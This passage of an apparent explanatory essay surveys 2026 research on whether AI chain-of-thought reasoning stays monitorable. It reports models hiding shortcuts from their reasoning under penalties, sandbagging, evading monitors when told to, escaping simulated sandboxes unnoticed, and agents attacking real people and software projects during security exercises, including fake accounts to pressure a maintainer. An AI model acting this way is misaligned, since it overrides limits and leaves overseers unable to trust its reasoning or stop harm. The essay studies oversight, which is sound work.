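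The 50-point threshold is not sharp either. On a set of hard mathematics problems, accuracy rose 45 points, from 11% to 56%, while CIR rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42.

The researchers' example from these problems shows that the two measures are poor indicators of soundness. The model had to find the area where *y* is at least |*x*| and at most 3 − |*x*|, which is a square standing on one corner, with an area of 4.5. After training, the model wrote a long and detailed solution that described a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5). That triangle's area also happens to be 4.5, so the model would have received the full reward despite describing the wrong shape.

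### Two ways to improve the text

The researchers tried two remedies. In the first, they chose eight tasks on which both measures had been close to zero and collected step-by-step explanations from a stronger model, o3-mini. They trained the small model to imitate between 2 and 512 of these explanations, leaving out the final answers, and then rewarded it for results as before. The table gives approximate averages at the end of training.

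| Explanations imitated first | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy also improved, from about 30% without the explanations to between 50% and 63% with them. The model apparently could have used written steps on these tasks before, but rewarding outcomes alone had not led it to do so.

The second remedy needs no expert explanations. The researchers added either SR or CIR to the reward *r* for each attempt. Rewarding one measure generally improved the other, and accuracy stayed about the same. A model could inflate its sufficiency score by copying the question into its text, so the researchers also calculated a stricter score after removing any paraphrase of the question, and that score improved too.

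Some of the resulting text is still poor. In one task, the model had to count the swaps needed to make a string of ones and zeros alternate. The version rewarded for causal importance filled two lists with numbers such as 992 and 210, without showing where they came from, and concluded that the string needed 557 swaps. For the string 11111000000, the version rewarded for sufficiency calculated that two possible patterns each needed ten swaps, then answered −1 "because both scenarios require the same number". If the model may swap any two characters, three swaps are enough.

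Both texts could score well, because the first depends on the numbers the model wrote and the second leads a reader to a definite answer. The remedies make text more useful for finding out how a model reached its answer, including when it went wrong. They neither make the reasoning sound nor test whether the model left out an influence such as a planted hint.

All the models in the study were small, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and their developers had not already trained them to reason at length. The largest ended with higher sufficiency on more tasks, although its causal importance stayed close to zero on some. The exact scores are therefore a poor guide to how leading models would score.

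OpenAI saw a sign of a related problem in o3. By the end of the training that made the model more capable, its reasoning about tests and grading had become so elaborate in some scenarios that researchers struggled to tell whether it thought it was being evaluated. This observation comes from one model's training, so it does not show that outcome-based reward was the cause.

### When training on results makes reasoning easier to monitor

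Training on results can also help an overseer. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, trained two models, with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, rewarding only correct answers and the right format. They tested the models mainly with planted hints. Another model, the monitor, read each chain of thought and judged whether the hint had influenced the answer. The monitorability score is the share of influenced answers the monitor detected, multiplied by the share of uninfluenced answers it correctly cleared. Detecting 80% of the influenced answers and clearing 75% of the others would give a score of 0.60.

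The table shows how far the score rose with different training material, averaged over the two models.

| Training material | Best gain in first 300 steps | Further change by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All subjects | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Most of the improvement in monitorability came early in training. The first column probably exaggerates the improvement, because it uses the highest score from several points in training, and some of those scores will be high by chance. The gains also depended heavily on the training material. Training the larger model on science alone made it considerably harder to monitor on questions about code. Monitorability did not reliably improve when the answers did.

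Xiong and colleagues looked for the cause inside the models. Monitorability tended to rise as responses became less varied and attention to the prompt increased, and to fall as attention from the final answer to the chain of thought increased. They warn that this could give overseers a "false sense of monitorability", because a model that attends closely to its prompt may mention a hint from it even if its answer does not depend much on the reasoning it writes.

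To test this, they changed the conclusion at the end of a chain of thought and checked whether the model's answer changed with it. For the larger model, the versions that were easier to monitor also tended to follow their written conclusions more closely, but the smaller model's results were mixed. Attention is only a rough guide to what a model relies on, so the larger model's results are a reason to think at least some of the improvement was real.

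Xiong and colleagues' results are compatible with those of Yu and colleagues, because the two studies measured different things and began with different models. Xiong and colleagues used models that had already learned to write long chains of thought, which resembles the first of Yu and colleagues' remedies. Yu and colleagues also found that tasks with higher CIR and SR before training tended to have higher scores afterwards. Outcome-based reward may strengthen useful written reasoning that a model already produces, but be much less likely to create it.

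The training setup also affects monitorability. When Xiong and colleagues doubled the maximum length of the smaller model's responses during training, its average monitorability score fell from 0.36 to 0.29. The model scored 0.39 when trained on easy problems but only 0.21 when trained on very hard ones, probably because it seldom found a right answer to the hard problems to learn from.

### Google's accidental experiment

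A developer who wants better reasoning could reward the written reasoning directly or penalise it for describing misconduct. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, in which Google accidentally did the second when a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected what the model wrote in its chain of thought.

According to figures quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the model was becoming more honest.

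Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start, and the signs in its solutions accurately track the number it took. It would have mentioned 888 of them and left 112 unmentioned. At the end it would have taken 1,260, mentioned about 801 and left about 459 unmentioned, roughly four times as many as at the start. Wording about shortcuts fell much more than the drop from 888 to 801, so the model may also have discussed shortcuts more briefly or in less obvious terms.

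In a comparable run where the chain of thought was no longer visible, the wording stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to write less about shortcuts, but not that it caused the model to take more of them, since the ordinary reward for results could have caused that increase. Both findings come from a small run, so the size of the effect could be quite different in a leading model.

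### Why rewarding good reasons can produce only the look of them

A model can respond to this kind of penalty by changing what it does or by changing only what it writes. Changing only the writing is often easier, and it lets the model keep any reward it gets from the shortcut.

Suppose the hotel's agent passes its tests 60% of the time when it looks for the real fault and 90% when it copies expected numbers from the tests. A pass earns 1 point. The developer then subtracts 0.5 points whenever the chain of thought mentions copying.

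| What the agent does | Average reward before the penalty | Average reward after it |
|---|---|---|
| Looks for the real fault | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Copies and mentions it | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Copies without mentioning it | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Before the penalty, the agent gained nothing by leaving the copying out of its written reasoning. Training now favours an agent that copies without mentioning it, so the developer loses the evidence that would have exposed the copying.

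The penalty would work as intended if the agent could not copy without writing about it, because looking for the real fault would then be its best remaining option. METR's experiments with complicated clues suggest that some shortcuts require written work. However, the agent might learn to describe the same steps in innocent language, and copying a number takes only one step, so it may not require written work at all.

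Rewarding good reasons creates the same problem. If a grader rewards chains of thought that discuss leap years, the agent can discuss leap years and still copy the number. This is more of a concern when an overseer reads the text to find out what the agent relied on than when the text is itself the product, as with a tutor's worked solution or the reasons written by the judging models that Wang and colleagues rewarded for matching experts' reasons.

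Yu and colleagues' second remedy is meant to avoid this dilemma, because CIR rewards text for its effect on the answer, not its appearance. A model cannot earn that reward with a chain of thought it ignores. But it could still earn it by relying on text that describes an improper influence as something else, so the remedy only partly solves the problem.

The developer could instead leave the text alone and make the shortcut less successful. If hidden tests cut the copying agent's success rate from 90% to 30%, it would get more reward by looking for the real fault than by copying, whether or not it wrote about copying. The developer could still read the chains of thought to find out which shortcuts the tests need to catch. That would still put some indirect pressure on the text, because the developer will fix the shortcuts that agents write about while training continues to reward those they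 leave out.

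## Whether reasons become harder to check as models improve

The hotel will probably replace its agent with a newer model within a year. According to premise 3, the new agent will write better patches, but the engineer's evidence about its reasons will not improve as much. Missed hints and invented explanations show that this evidence is unreliable, but not that it is getting worse or falling behind the tests the engineer runs on the patches.

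### What would have to be measured

To find out whether the gap is growing, researchers would have to measure how reliable an outcome check and a reason check are on the same tasks, then repeat both measurements on later models. For the outcome check, they could measure how well the hotel's tests separate good patches from bad ones. For the reason check, they could measure how well a monitor can tell whether the agent relied on those tests. The gap is the outcome check's reliability minus the reason check's. If the outcome check's reliability stayed at 0.95 from one model to the next while the reason check's fell from 0.80 to 0.60, the gap would widen from 0.15 to 0.35. It would also widen if the reason check's reliability stayed the same and the outcome check's rose.

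The result could depend on the choice of tasks. If every model gets the same tasks, newer models will find them easier and may write less while solving them. R could then fall even if those models still wrote plenty on tasks they found hard. But if researchers chose harder tasks for each new model, a change in O or R might come from the tasks rather than the models. A good study would report results for both the fixed tasks and the harder ones.

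The main studies of monitorability track reason checks, or abilities that probably affect them, and mostly leave out outcome checks. None of them measures O and R together, so the evidence for a widening gap is largely evidence that R is falling.

### OpenAI's monitorability score

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced a way to score R. A monitor reads an agent's chain of thought and predicts whether the run has some property, such as the agent's use of a hint. As in Xiong and colleagues' study, the score is the monitor's true positive rate (how often it flags runs that have the property) times its true negative rate (how often it doesn't flag runs that lack the property).

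Suppose the hotel's agent copies from the tests in 100 runs and repairs the fault without copying in the other 900. A monitor that cleared every run would be right 90% of the time but score 0, because it caught none of the copying. A monitor that flipped a coin for each run would score about 0.25.

A chain of thought can leave things out and still earn a high score. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. Its text is not completely faithful, but the omission doesn't hinder a monitor that can supply the same fact.

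OpenAI used 13 evaluations. In some, researchers changed the input and tested whether the monitor could tell why the model's behaviour had changed. In others, experts listed the few possible ways to solve a problem, and the monitor had to identify the steps the model took. In the rest, the monitor had to predict something about the output, such as whether a program cheats its tests. An engineer could often tell this by inspecting the program, so an average over all 13 doesn't measure only how well the monitor can check the model's reasons.

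In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only actions and answers. Models that reasoned for longer were usually easier to monitor. In two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs, monitorability rose early and then changed little, although OpenAI warned that much larger runs might reduce it.

OpenAI also trained models with different amounts of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The largest amount was about a hundred times the smallest. A small model that reasoned at length could roughly match a large model that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. Choosing the small model requires extra computing and gives slightly worse results, drawbacks that OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". OpenAI trained only one model of each size, and the medium-sized one did not fit the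 trend.

If longer reasoning is easier to monitor, as these findings suggest, and a better model can solve the same problem with less reasoning, then its reasoning on that problem will tend to be harder to monitor.

### An apparent decline that was noise

A score can fall even when the model has not become harder to monitor. In its evaluations that change the input, OpenAI runs the model 30 times with a hint and 30 times without. If the model picks the hinted answer 18 times with the hint and 6 times without, the rate rises from 20% to 60%, and the hint accounts for about two-thirds of the 18 hinted answers. But when a hint has no effect, chance will produce an apparent increase on up to half of the questions. The monitor then scores badly on those questions because it fails to find an influence that did not exist.

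Guan and colleagues found that this had happened in a test of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly). OpenAI's score had dropped late in one training run, when the model had largely stopped sandbagging and many of its wrong answers were ordinary mistakes. The researchers now use 18 of the 30 answers from each version to decide whether the hint had a clear effect, and calculate the score from the other 12. After this correction, too few usable questions remained to report a score for the late part of the run.

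A model can therefore look harder to monitor because it behaves better. OpenAI introduced the correction months before it released GPT-6 Astra, so this error is less likely to explain the lower scores it reported for that model.

### Control over the written reasoning

An overseer who reads a model's chain of thought must also consider whether the model can control what appears in it. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* tested this by instructing models to follow rules in their reasoning, such as writing only in lowercase. A model that cannot follow such rules probably cannot shape its reasoning to mislead an overseer either.

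None of the 13 models could reliably follow the instructions. Their success rates ranged from 0.1% to 15.4% on more than 13,000 tasks. Models often wrote that they were breaking an instruction, then kept breaking it. Larger models had somewhat more control, but all models had less when they reasoned for longer. Reinforcement learning on mathematics cut one small open model's success rate more than tenfold.

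This was the most hopeful result in 2026 about checking a model's reasons, because it suggested that further training might even make the text more trustworthy. But OpenAI said it did not know why control was so low or whether it would stay low.

The success rate rose within six months. The Astra system card, quoted in the LessWrong post *Astra is hard to monitor*, gives rates for chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens. GPT-5.5 followed the instructions 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. These rates can be compared with each other, but not directly with the 15.4% from March, because they cover only one range of lengths.

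The test measures what a model can do when asked, and OpenAI describes it as a practical proxy. A model that can write in lowercase on request may never hide anything. The result still weakens the March argument, which relied on models being unable to control their text.

### What OpenAI disclosed about Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra in September, reports that Astra was better aligned than Sol but less monitorable. It was less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, and when OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could conceal reasoning inside unrelated text, and therefore thinks the problem may occur mostly in tasks that need little reasoning.

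The system card also contains the closest thing to a joint measurement of O and R. OpenAI compared a monitor that read only the chain of thought, one that saw only actions and outputs, and one that saw everything. *Astra is hard to monitor* reports that the monitor that read only the reasoning did worse on Astra than on earlier models, while the one that saw only actions did better. The post also quotes Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, as saying that the monitors the company uses in practice, which see both reasoning and actions, still worked reliably.

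This is what a widening gap would look like. But monitoring actions is only a rough substitute for checking outcomes, because a monitor looks for misconduct rather than testing a result against a stated standard. The comparison also covers only a few models from one company.

In some evaluations, however, Astra remained almost perfectly monitorable or stayed close to Sol's level. Some of the overall decline came from Astra writing less, and the post interprets OpenAI's results as showing that a monitor could still learn enough when Astra wrote at length. It also notes that the declines were concentrated in tests where a model's reasoning might count against it, such as those on destructive actions and health questions. Astra could be guarded about certain subjects, or those tests could need less written reasoning than the others. The scores alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

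OpenAI attributes the fall in monitorability to Astra's greater intelligence, not to direct training pressure on the chain of thought or to the model's design. The post replies that the fall was much larger than earlier trends would suggest. It points to recurrent depth, a design in which a network passes its activations through some of the same layers repeatedly before producing a token, so it can do more computation without writing anything. Astra uses a small amount of recurrent depth, and OpenAI believes the effect so far is minimal. The disagreement matters because a developer can reverse a design choice, but if greater capability alone caused the fall, later models will probably be even harder to monitor.

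Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, gives three reasons why chain-of-thought monitoring is becoming less reliable. Models have become better at reasoning about their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing any reasoning down. They also increasingly mix reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it hard to keep training pressure away from the reasoning. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, and the company had counted mainly on chain-of-thought monitoring to check whether alignment training works, so his admission that it can rely on monitoring less and less deserves some weight.

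### Reasoning without writing

Unwritten reasoning is reasoning a model does without putting it into its chain of thought. Researchers measure it by making a model answer immediately and seeing how hard a problem it can still solve. They express difficulty as the time a person would need to solve the problem.

The largest reported jump comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？*, published in December by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), reports AISI's finding that Astra could solve mathematics problems that take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes. Both numbers are estimates of how hard the problems are, not of how long the models spent thinking.

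AISI's earlier estimate, in Astra's system card, was 30 minutes. It came with a warning that some of the problems might have been in Astra's training data, so the model could have remembered answers instead of working them out.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports a separate test on 37 sets of tasks, including logic puzzles, programming and languages as well as mathematics. The researchers estimated the model's time horizon, which is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, when it works without a chain of thought (CoT). They estimate that Astra's is probably 15 to 40 minutes, with a plausible range from 8 minutes to an hour. Their estimate for GPT-5.5 was 3 minutes.

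That range is wide because the tests had become too easy. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 sets, and fitting the usual curve to the shorter-answer tasks gave a horizon of about 150 minutes. The researchers thought this was unrealistic, so they added ten imaginary sets of much longer tasks and assumed that Astra would fail all of them, which lowered the estimate to 19 minutes. The main justification for this assumption, given in reply to a reader of the post, was that Astra already does badly on some short puzzles. The exact figure therefore depends a good deal on judgement.

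The raw scores don't depend on that assumption. On competition mathematics, GPT-5.5 got 39% right without written reasoning and Astra got 77%. The score rose from 63% to 100% on questions that require following a chain of lookups, but only from 25% to 31% on Sudoku.

A horizon measured at 50% success can also overstate what a model does reliably. With the imaginary tasks included, Astra's horizon at 80% success was only about a minute and a half.

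Even so, Astra arrived well ahead of forecast. Earlier predictions from the same line of research, based on data up to April 2026, were that horizons might pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

This growth weakens an argument for reading the chain of thought. In 2025, METR's experiments with complicated clues showed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always had to write down its working to use them. A newer model may be able to decipher some of them without writing. The hotel's engineer should also be less suspicious if the agent fixes the leap-year rule without writing out a search for the fault, because a better agent might have spotted it at once.

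### Why the trend may continue

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examined how different stages of training affect a model's unwritten reasoning and its control over the text. Better pretraining and some changes to a model's design improved unwritten reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase that control.

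The researchers judged pretraining by perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. Developers work hard to lower perplexity because doing so generally makes models more capable. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) gathers further evidence that models with lower perplexity tend to be better at reasoning they don't write out, and calls on all leading developers to publish how the two are related in their own models.

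If this relationship holds, developers cannot easily avoid the problem by being careful about what they reward. Other developers can avoid Google's mistake of accidentally penalizing written reasoning, but no developer is likely to give up better pretraining.

The finding about reinforcement learning seems to contradict the March result, in which this kind of training reduced control. But the March result came from one small model trained only on mathematics. Large developers use reinforcement learning on a much wider range of tasks, including some with messages and tools, and its effect on control may depend on the tasks used. Control increased during Astra's training.

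OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent. The weakest part of this argument is the inference from what models can do to what they will do. A model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still write it out, and a developer might encourage it to.

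### The UK institute's findings

AISI does not sell models, so its results are a useful addition to the developers' own. Its *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, published in May 2026, drew on 25 interviews with experts to describe how oversight might get worse. By December, AISI had measurements from its tests of unreleased models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

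According to 凤凰网, recent models were better than older ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when AISI told them to, but they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI gives no figures for how often models do anything similar in ordinary use. According to the same article, Google acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than its predecessor, so the decline is not limited to OpenAI.

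One of AISI's results suggests that checking what models do may be getting harder too. AISI told models to break out of simulated environments while a monitor watched their actions but did not read their reasoning. In the least protected environment, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos had its safeguards turned off, and it refused to take part in 64% of its runs across all environments. If it refused equally often in the least protected one, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of runs there.

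The monitor caught nearly all the attempts that required the most complicated actions. AISI thinks monitoring is still useful, especially for misconduct that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trends will reverse on their own.

OpenAI found that monitoring actions worked better on Astra than on earlier models, while AISI found that it worked worse on Mythos. Both findings can be right because the models and tasks were different. These mixed results make it risky to assume that checks on what a model does will keep working while checks on its reasons fail.

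### Long, open-ended work

One objection is that the gap may not be widening everywhere, because outcome checks also get worse as work becomes longer and less well defined. Suppose the hotel lets an agent run its reservations for a month. No test suite exists for checking whether the month was well run. If O fell from 0.85 to 0.60 as agents took on such work, while R fell from 0.70 to 0.50, the gap would shrink from 0.15 to 0.10 even though both checks had become less reliable.

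There is some evidence that outcome checks do weaken in this way. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained for long-running tasks and released to a limited number of its staff. The model failed in new ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to write new tests. In separate work on cheating in capability tests, AISI treats the number of attempts its monitor detected as a lower bound, because the monitor may have missed some. Undetected cheating would inflate a model's test scores.

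Pachocki adds that current training methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than those that are hard to measure, and that the results of large training runs become harder to interpret as models improve. If so, measured progress may increasingly overstate progress on the work that is hardest to measure.

The objection works against the claim that the gap grows on every kind of task. It is weak in formal mathematics, because proof checkers should keep O high there while R falls, but mathematicians have little practical need for R in that field.

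Long projects produce no such proof, so researchers would have to measure the reliability of both checks to know which is declining faster. If the gap had closed only because the hotel's tests had become as unreliable as its monitor, the hotel would have little reason to be reassured.

### New ways to read models

The other serious objection is that better methods could raise R again. OpenAI found in 2025 that more capable monitors generally did better, as did monitors that reasoned for longer. A new generation of models therefore brings better monitors as well as agents whose reasons are harder to check. This improvement has a limit, though, because even an excellent monitor cannot find a reason in text that does not contain it.

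An overseer can sometimes get more text to check by asking the model follow-up questions. OpenAI asked models about their completed work, such as whether they had used a hint, and this made them easier to monitor, particularly when they had reasoned only briefly the first time. Most of the extra information was in the chain of thought the models wrote before answering, and the answers alone helped less. The hotel could question its agent this way about a suspicious patch, and would pay for the extra computing only when it had a reason to ask.

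Methods that read a model's activations could in principle detect reasoning that does not appear in its text. Pachocki hopes to combine them with chain-of-thought monitoring. The results so far give limited support to that hope, because the tools Karvonen and colleagues tested added nothing to what a predictor could learn from reading the conversation. But they studied the causes of ordinary behaviour, and a monitor trained to recognise one kind of misconduct might do better.

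Developers might also train models to be more monitorable. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a chain of thought for how much it reveals about the model's output, measured as mutual information. No monitor grades the text, so the model does not learn to satisfy a particular one. The method improved monitorability in all three tested models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, in one case because earlier training had compressed it. It also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models whose reasoning had not been degraded.

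This is the best direct evidence that a decline can be reversed, but it is not yet evidence that the method would work on a model like Astra, whose monitorability fell for reasons still in dispute. Like the rewards that Yu and colleagues tried, this reward does not test whether the text leaves out an influence on the output.

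## Which oversight tasks need reasons

According to Premise 4, some oversight tasks require knowing a model's reasons. If no decision depended on those reasons, overseers could ignore the decline in monitorability. A task requires knowing the reasons if overseers might need to decide differently about two systems that have the same checked results but different reasons.

Checking the hotel's calendar doesn't require knowing the agent's reasons. Once the engineer has compared the count of nights for every date and length of stay, it makes no difference whether the agent copied the patch or worked it out. The payment code has no tests, so choosing an agent to work on it does require knowing the agent's reasons. The steady agent should get the job rather than the conditional one, although both repaired all 100 old faults.

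The engineer can't tell from a yes how much a reason check is worth. Suppose the steady agent is still nine times as likely as the conditional one. On the payment code, a steady agent would save the hotel €10,000 a year and a conditional agent would cost it €200,000. Approving the agent without knowing which it is would lose €11,000 on average (0.9 × 10,000 − 0.1 × 200,000), so the engineer should refuse. With a perfect reason check, the engineer could approve only a steady agent and gain €9,000 on average.

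An unreliable check is worth far less. If it caught 60% of conditional agents and wrongly rejected 10% of steady ones, approving every agent that passed would gain only €100 on average.

The hotel could also set a spending limit. If the limit capped the loss from a conditional agent at €5,000, the engineer could approve the agent without checking its reasons and still gain €8,500 on average. So even when reasons matter to a decision, an overseer may need only part of the reason, or may be able to use a cheaper safeguard instead.

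### Approving a system for untested conditions

To decide about the payment code, the engineer only needs to know whether the agent's careful work depends on something the payment code lacks, such as tests. The engineer can hide the tests for some of the old faults, let the agent repair those faults, and then run the tests on its patches. A steady agent's patches would pass about as often as before, and a conditional agent's would probably pass less often.

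This works only if the engineer suspects that the tests matter. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during security exercises. Its pre-release tests had given no warning of misconduct this serious. Anthropic had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

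Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *The Open-Box Fallacy*, argue that regulators should not make approval depend on understanding a model's inner workings. Hospitals let surgeons operate without a theory of how surgeons think. They rely on exams, supervised practice, patients' outcomes, malpractice claims and the power to withdraw permission. For AI, Konrad and colleagues would approve one specific use at a time, and only if it met six requirements:

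- Real use stays within the approved purpose.
- Someone can check the outputs.
- Monitoring detects failures after release.
- A named party is responsible.
- People affected by a decision can obtain reasons and appeal.
- The operator has set conditions for withdrawing the system.

Each requirement scores 1 if the system meets it and 0 if not, and the overall score is the lowest of the six. A hotel that met every requirement except the conditions for withdrawal would average 0.83, but its overall score would be 0, so it could not use the agent.

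This is a good case against waiting for researchers to explain the whole network, but a weaker one against reason checks, because a counterfactual test doesn't require looking inside the model. One of the six requirements also lets affected people obtain reasons. The safeguards meant to replace an explanation are often missing. Konrad and colleagues cite a review of documents for AI medical devices approved in the United States, which found that only 9% included a forward-looking study of how the device performed after release.

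The comparison with surgeons is also limited because copies of a model share the same flaws. Suppose each of 1,000 surgeons has a separate 1% chance of a dangerous habit that exams miss. About ten of them will have it. If 1,000 hospitals instead use copies of one model with the same 1% chance, there is a 99% chance that no hospital has the problem and a 1% chance that all of them do. But the first failure anyone notices is a warning about every copy, so good monitoring could protect the other hospitals unless the model fails everywhere on the same day.

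Monitoring an agent's actions can replace checking its reasons if failures are visible and the hotel can survive the first one. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) describes monitoring actions alone as a minimum safeguard that works when harmful actions are obviously incriminating. Monitoring would easily catch an agent that sends the hotel's money to a stranger, but it might miss one that writes payment code with a subtle weakness. By the time somebody exploited the weakness, it would be too late to withdraw the agent's permission.

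### Accepting work that nobody can judge soon

People can't judge some work until long after they receive it. A new method for training AI models might succeed in small experiments but fail at full scale, and people may not be able to test a prediction that a future model will be safe until they are already using the model.

Until then, a company that wants a new discovery has to rely heavily on the agent's own write-up, which may be more convincing than it should be. Konrad and colleagues cite a study which found that training models on human feedback can make their wrong answers to complex questions and programming tasks more convincing to the people judging them.

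Suppose two agents send this company the same method, code and successful experiment. One agent chose the method in advance and tested it once. The other tried 40 methods and reported only the best. If none of the 40 had a real effect, and each had a 5% chance of looking successful by luck, the chance of at least one apparent success would be 87% (1 − 0.95⁴⁰). The company should trust the first agent much more, although the two submissions are identical.

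The company needs to know how the agent chose what to report. An agent might overstate its results from poor judgement or because training rewarded confident reports, and the company needs to know which only if it wants to correct the agent.

Ordinary scientific precautions can replace much of this check on the agent's reasons. The company can log every experiment in a file the agent cannot edit, make the agent register its plans first, and have someone else repeat the final experiment on new data. But a log can't show why the agent never ran the experiment that would have refuted its method. The company would need an expert to notice the omission, and might need the agent's chain of thought to learn whether it had considered the experiment and dropped it.

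People also overstate their research, and scientists deal with this without knowing each other's motives, partly by repeating experiments. If agents produced 1,000 results a month and people could repeat 50 of the experiments, they could choose the 50 at random after the agents had submitted everything. This would give a fair estimate of how many of the 1,000 results were wrong, because the agents couldn't take more care over the ones to be checked. Random checks are a good substitute for learning an agent's reasons when experiments are quick to repeat. They don't help with a prediction about a future model, because nobody can test the prediction until the model exists.

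### Investigating an incident

Suppose the hotel's agent deletes a year of bookings. The guests lose the same bookings whatever the reason, but the right response depends on why the agent did it. If it misread an unclear instruction, the engineer should rewrite the instruction. If it mistook the real database for a practice copy, the engineer should label the two more clearly. If it saw plenty of evidence that the database was real and went ahead because deleting it was the quickest way to finish the task, better labels would not fix that, and the hotel should probably take away the agent's access.

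A real investigation of this kind followed tests by the UK's AISI in July 2026. Over four days, AI agents in security exercises acted against real people and organisations on the internet. Willison quotes AISI's count of 19 such cases in 122 attempts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports nine cases in Mythos 5's 43 runs. In the most serious one, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. To AISI's knowledge, nobody came to harm.

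Mythos 5 had written that the people it was targeting were simulated. If it attacked only because of that mistake, testers could prevent another attack by making clear which people were real. If it would have attacked anyway, they would need a different remedy.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI ran a counterfactual test in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before a key step in the attack and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let Mythos 5 continue, with another program imitating the internet, or asked it directly about the maintainer.

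After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that continuing would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But with all 16 in place, it still attacked in every run the researchers observed, so its mistake about the maintainer is a poor explanation of its behaviour.

An explicit order made much more difference. When the researchers also added a section telling Mythos 5 not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs. The model's restraint seems to have depended more on a direct prohibition than on the facts that made the attack wrong. Knowing this helps in choosing a remedy, but three attacks in 25 runs would still be far too many, and nobody can list every prohibition in advance.

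The researchers also examined how Mythos 5 justified its belief that the maintainer was simulated. The project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, and the model often took this as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent. A human who used such assistants would have the same file, so it doesn't favour either explanation. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this pattern motivated reasoning, since ordinary carelessness would probably have produced some errors in the other direction.

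Six of the seven models in this part of the study often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause harm. The result depends partly on what the researchers asked. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap between answers and actions in just three models.

These replays leave room for doubt because they were themselves simulations, and a model might recognise the simulation while working on the task but not when answering a question about it. AISI left GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study because it recognised simulations too often. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating attacks in simulations as important evidence, partly because even in real use, some models describe their surroundings as simulated.

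Anthropic's September assessment illustrates why the cause matters, because the company's models did similar damage for different reasons. The models were told during the exercises that they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected. In one incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a harmful package to a public software library. Clearer evidence that the library was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but had little effect on its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

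Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, identified its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name and was reachable from the exercise's network. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Stating clearly which systems are off limits would therefore help a good deal with Opus 4.7, but less with Mythos 5, which would also need different training or tighter restrictions.

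A third model stopped its attack as soon as it realised that its target was real. When Anthropic reran the model from earlier points, it continued the attack in most runs, so its restraint may have been luck rather than respect for real people's property.

Anthropic first described these incidents as closer to operational failures because its models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It now says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. When Anthropic accepted the models' explanation, the main problem seemed to be a faulty set-up. Further tests pointed to biased reasoning and to recklessness, which Anthropic defines as a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when doing so could cause harm.

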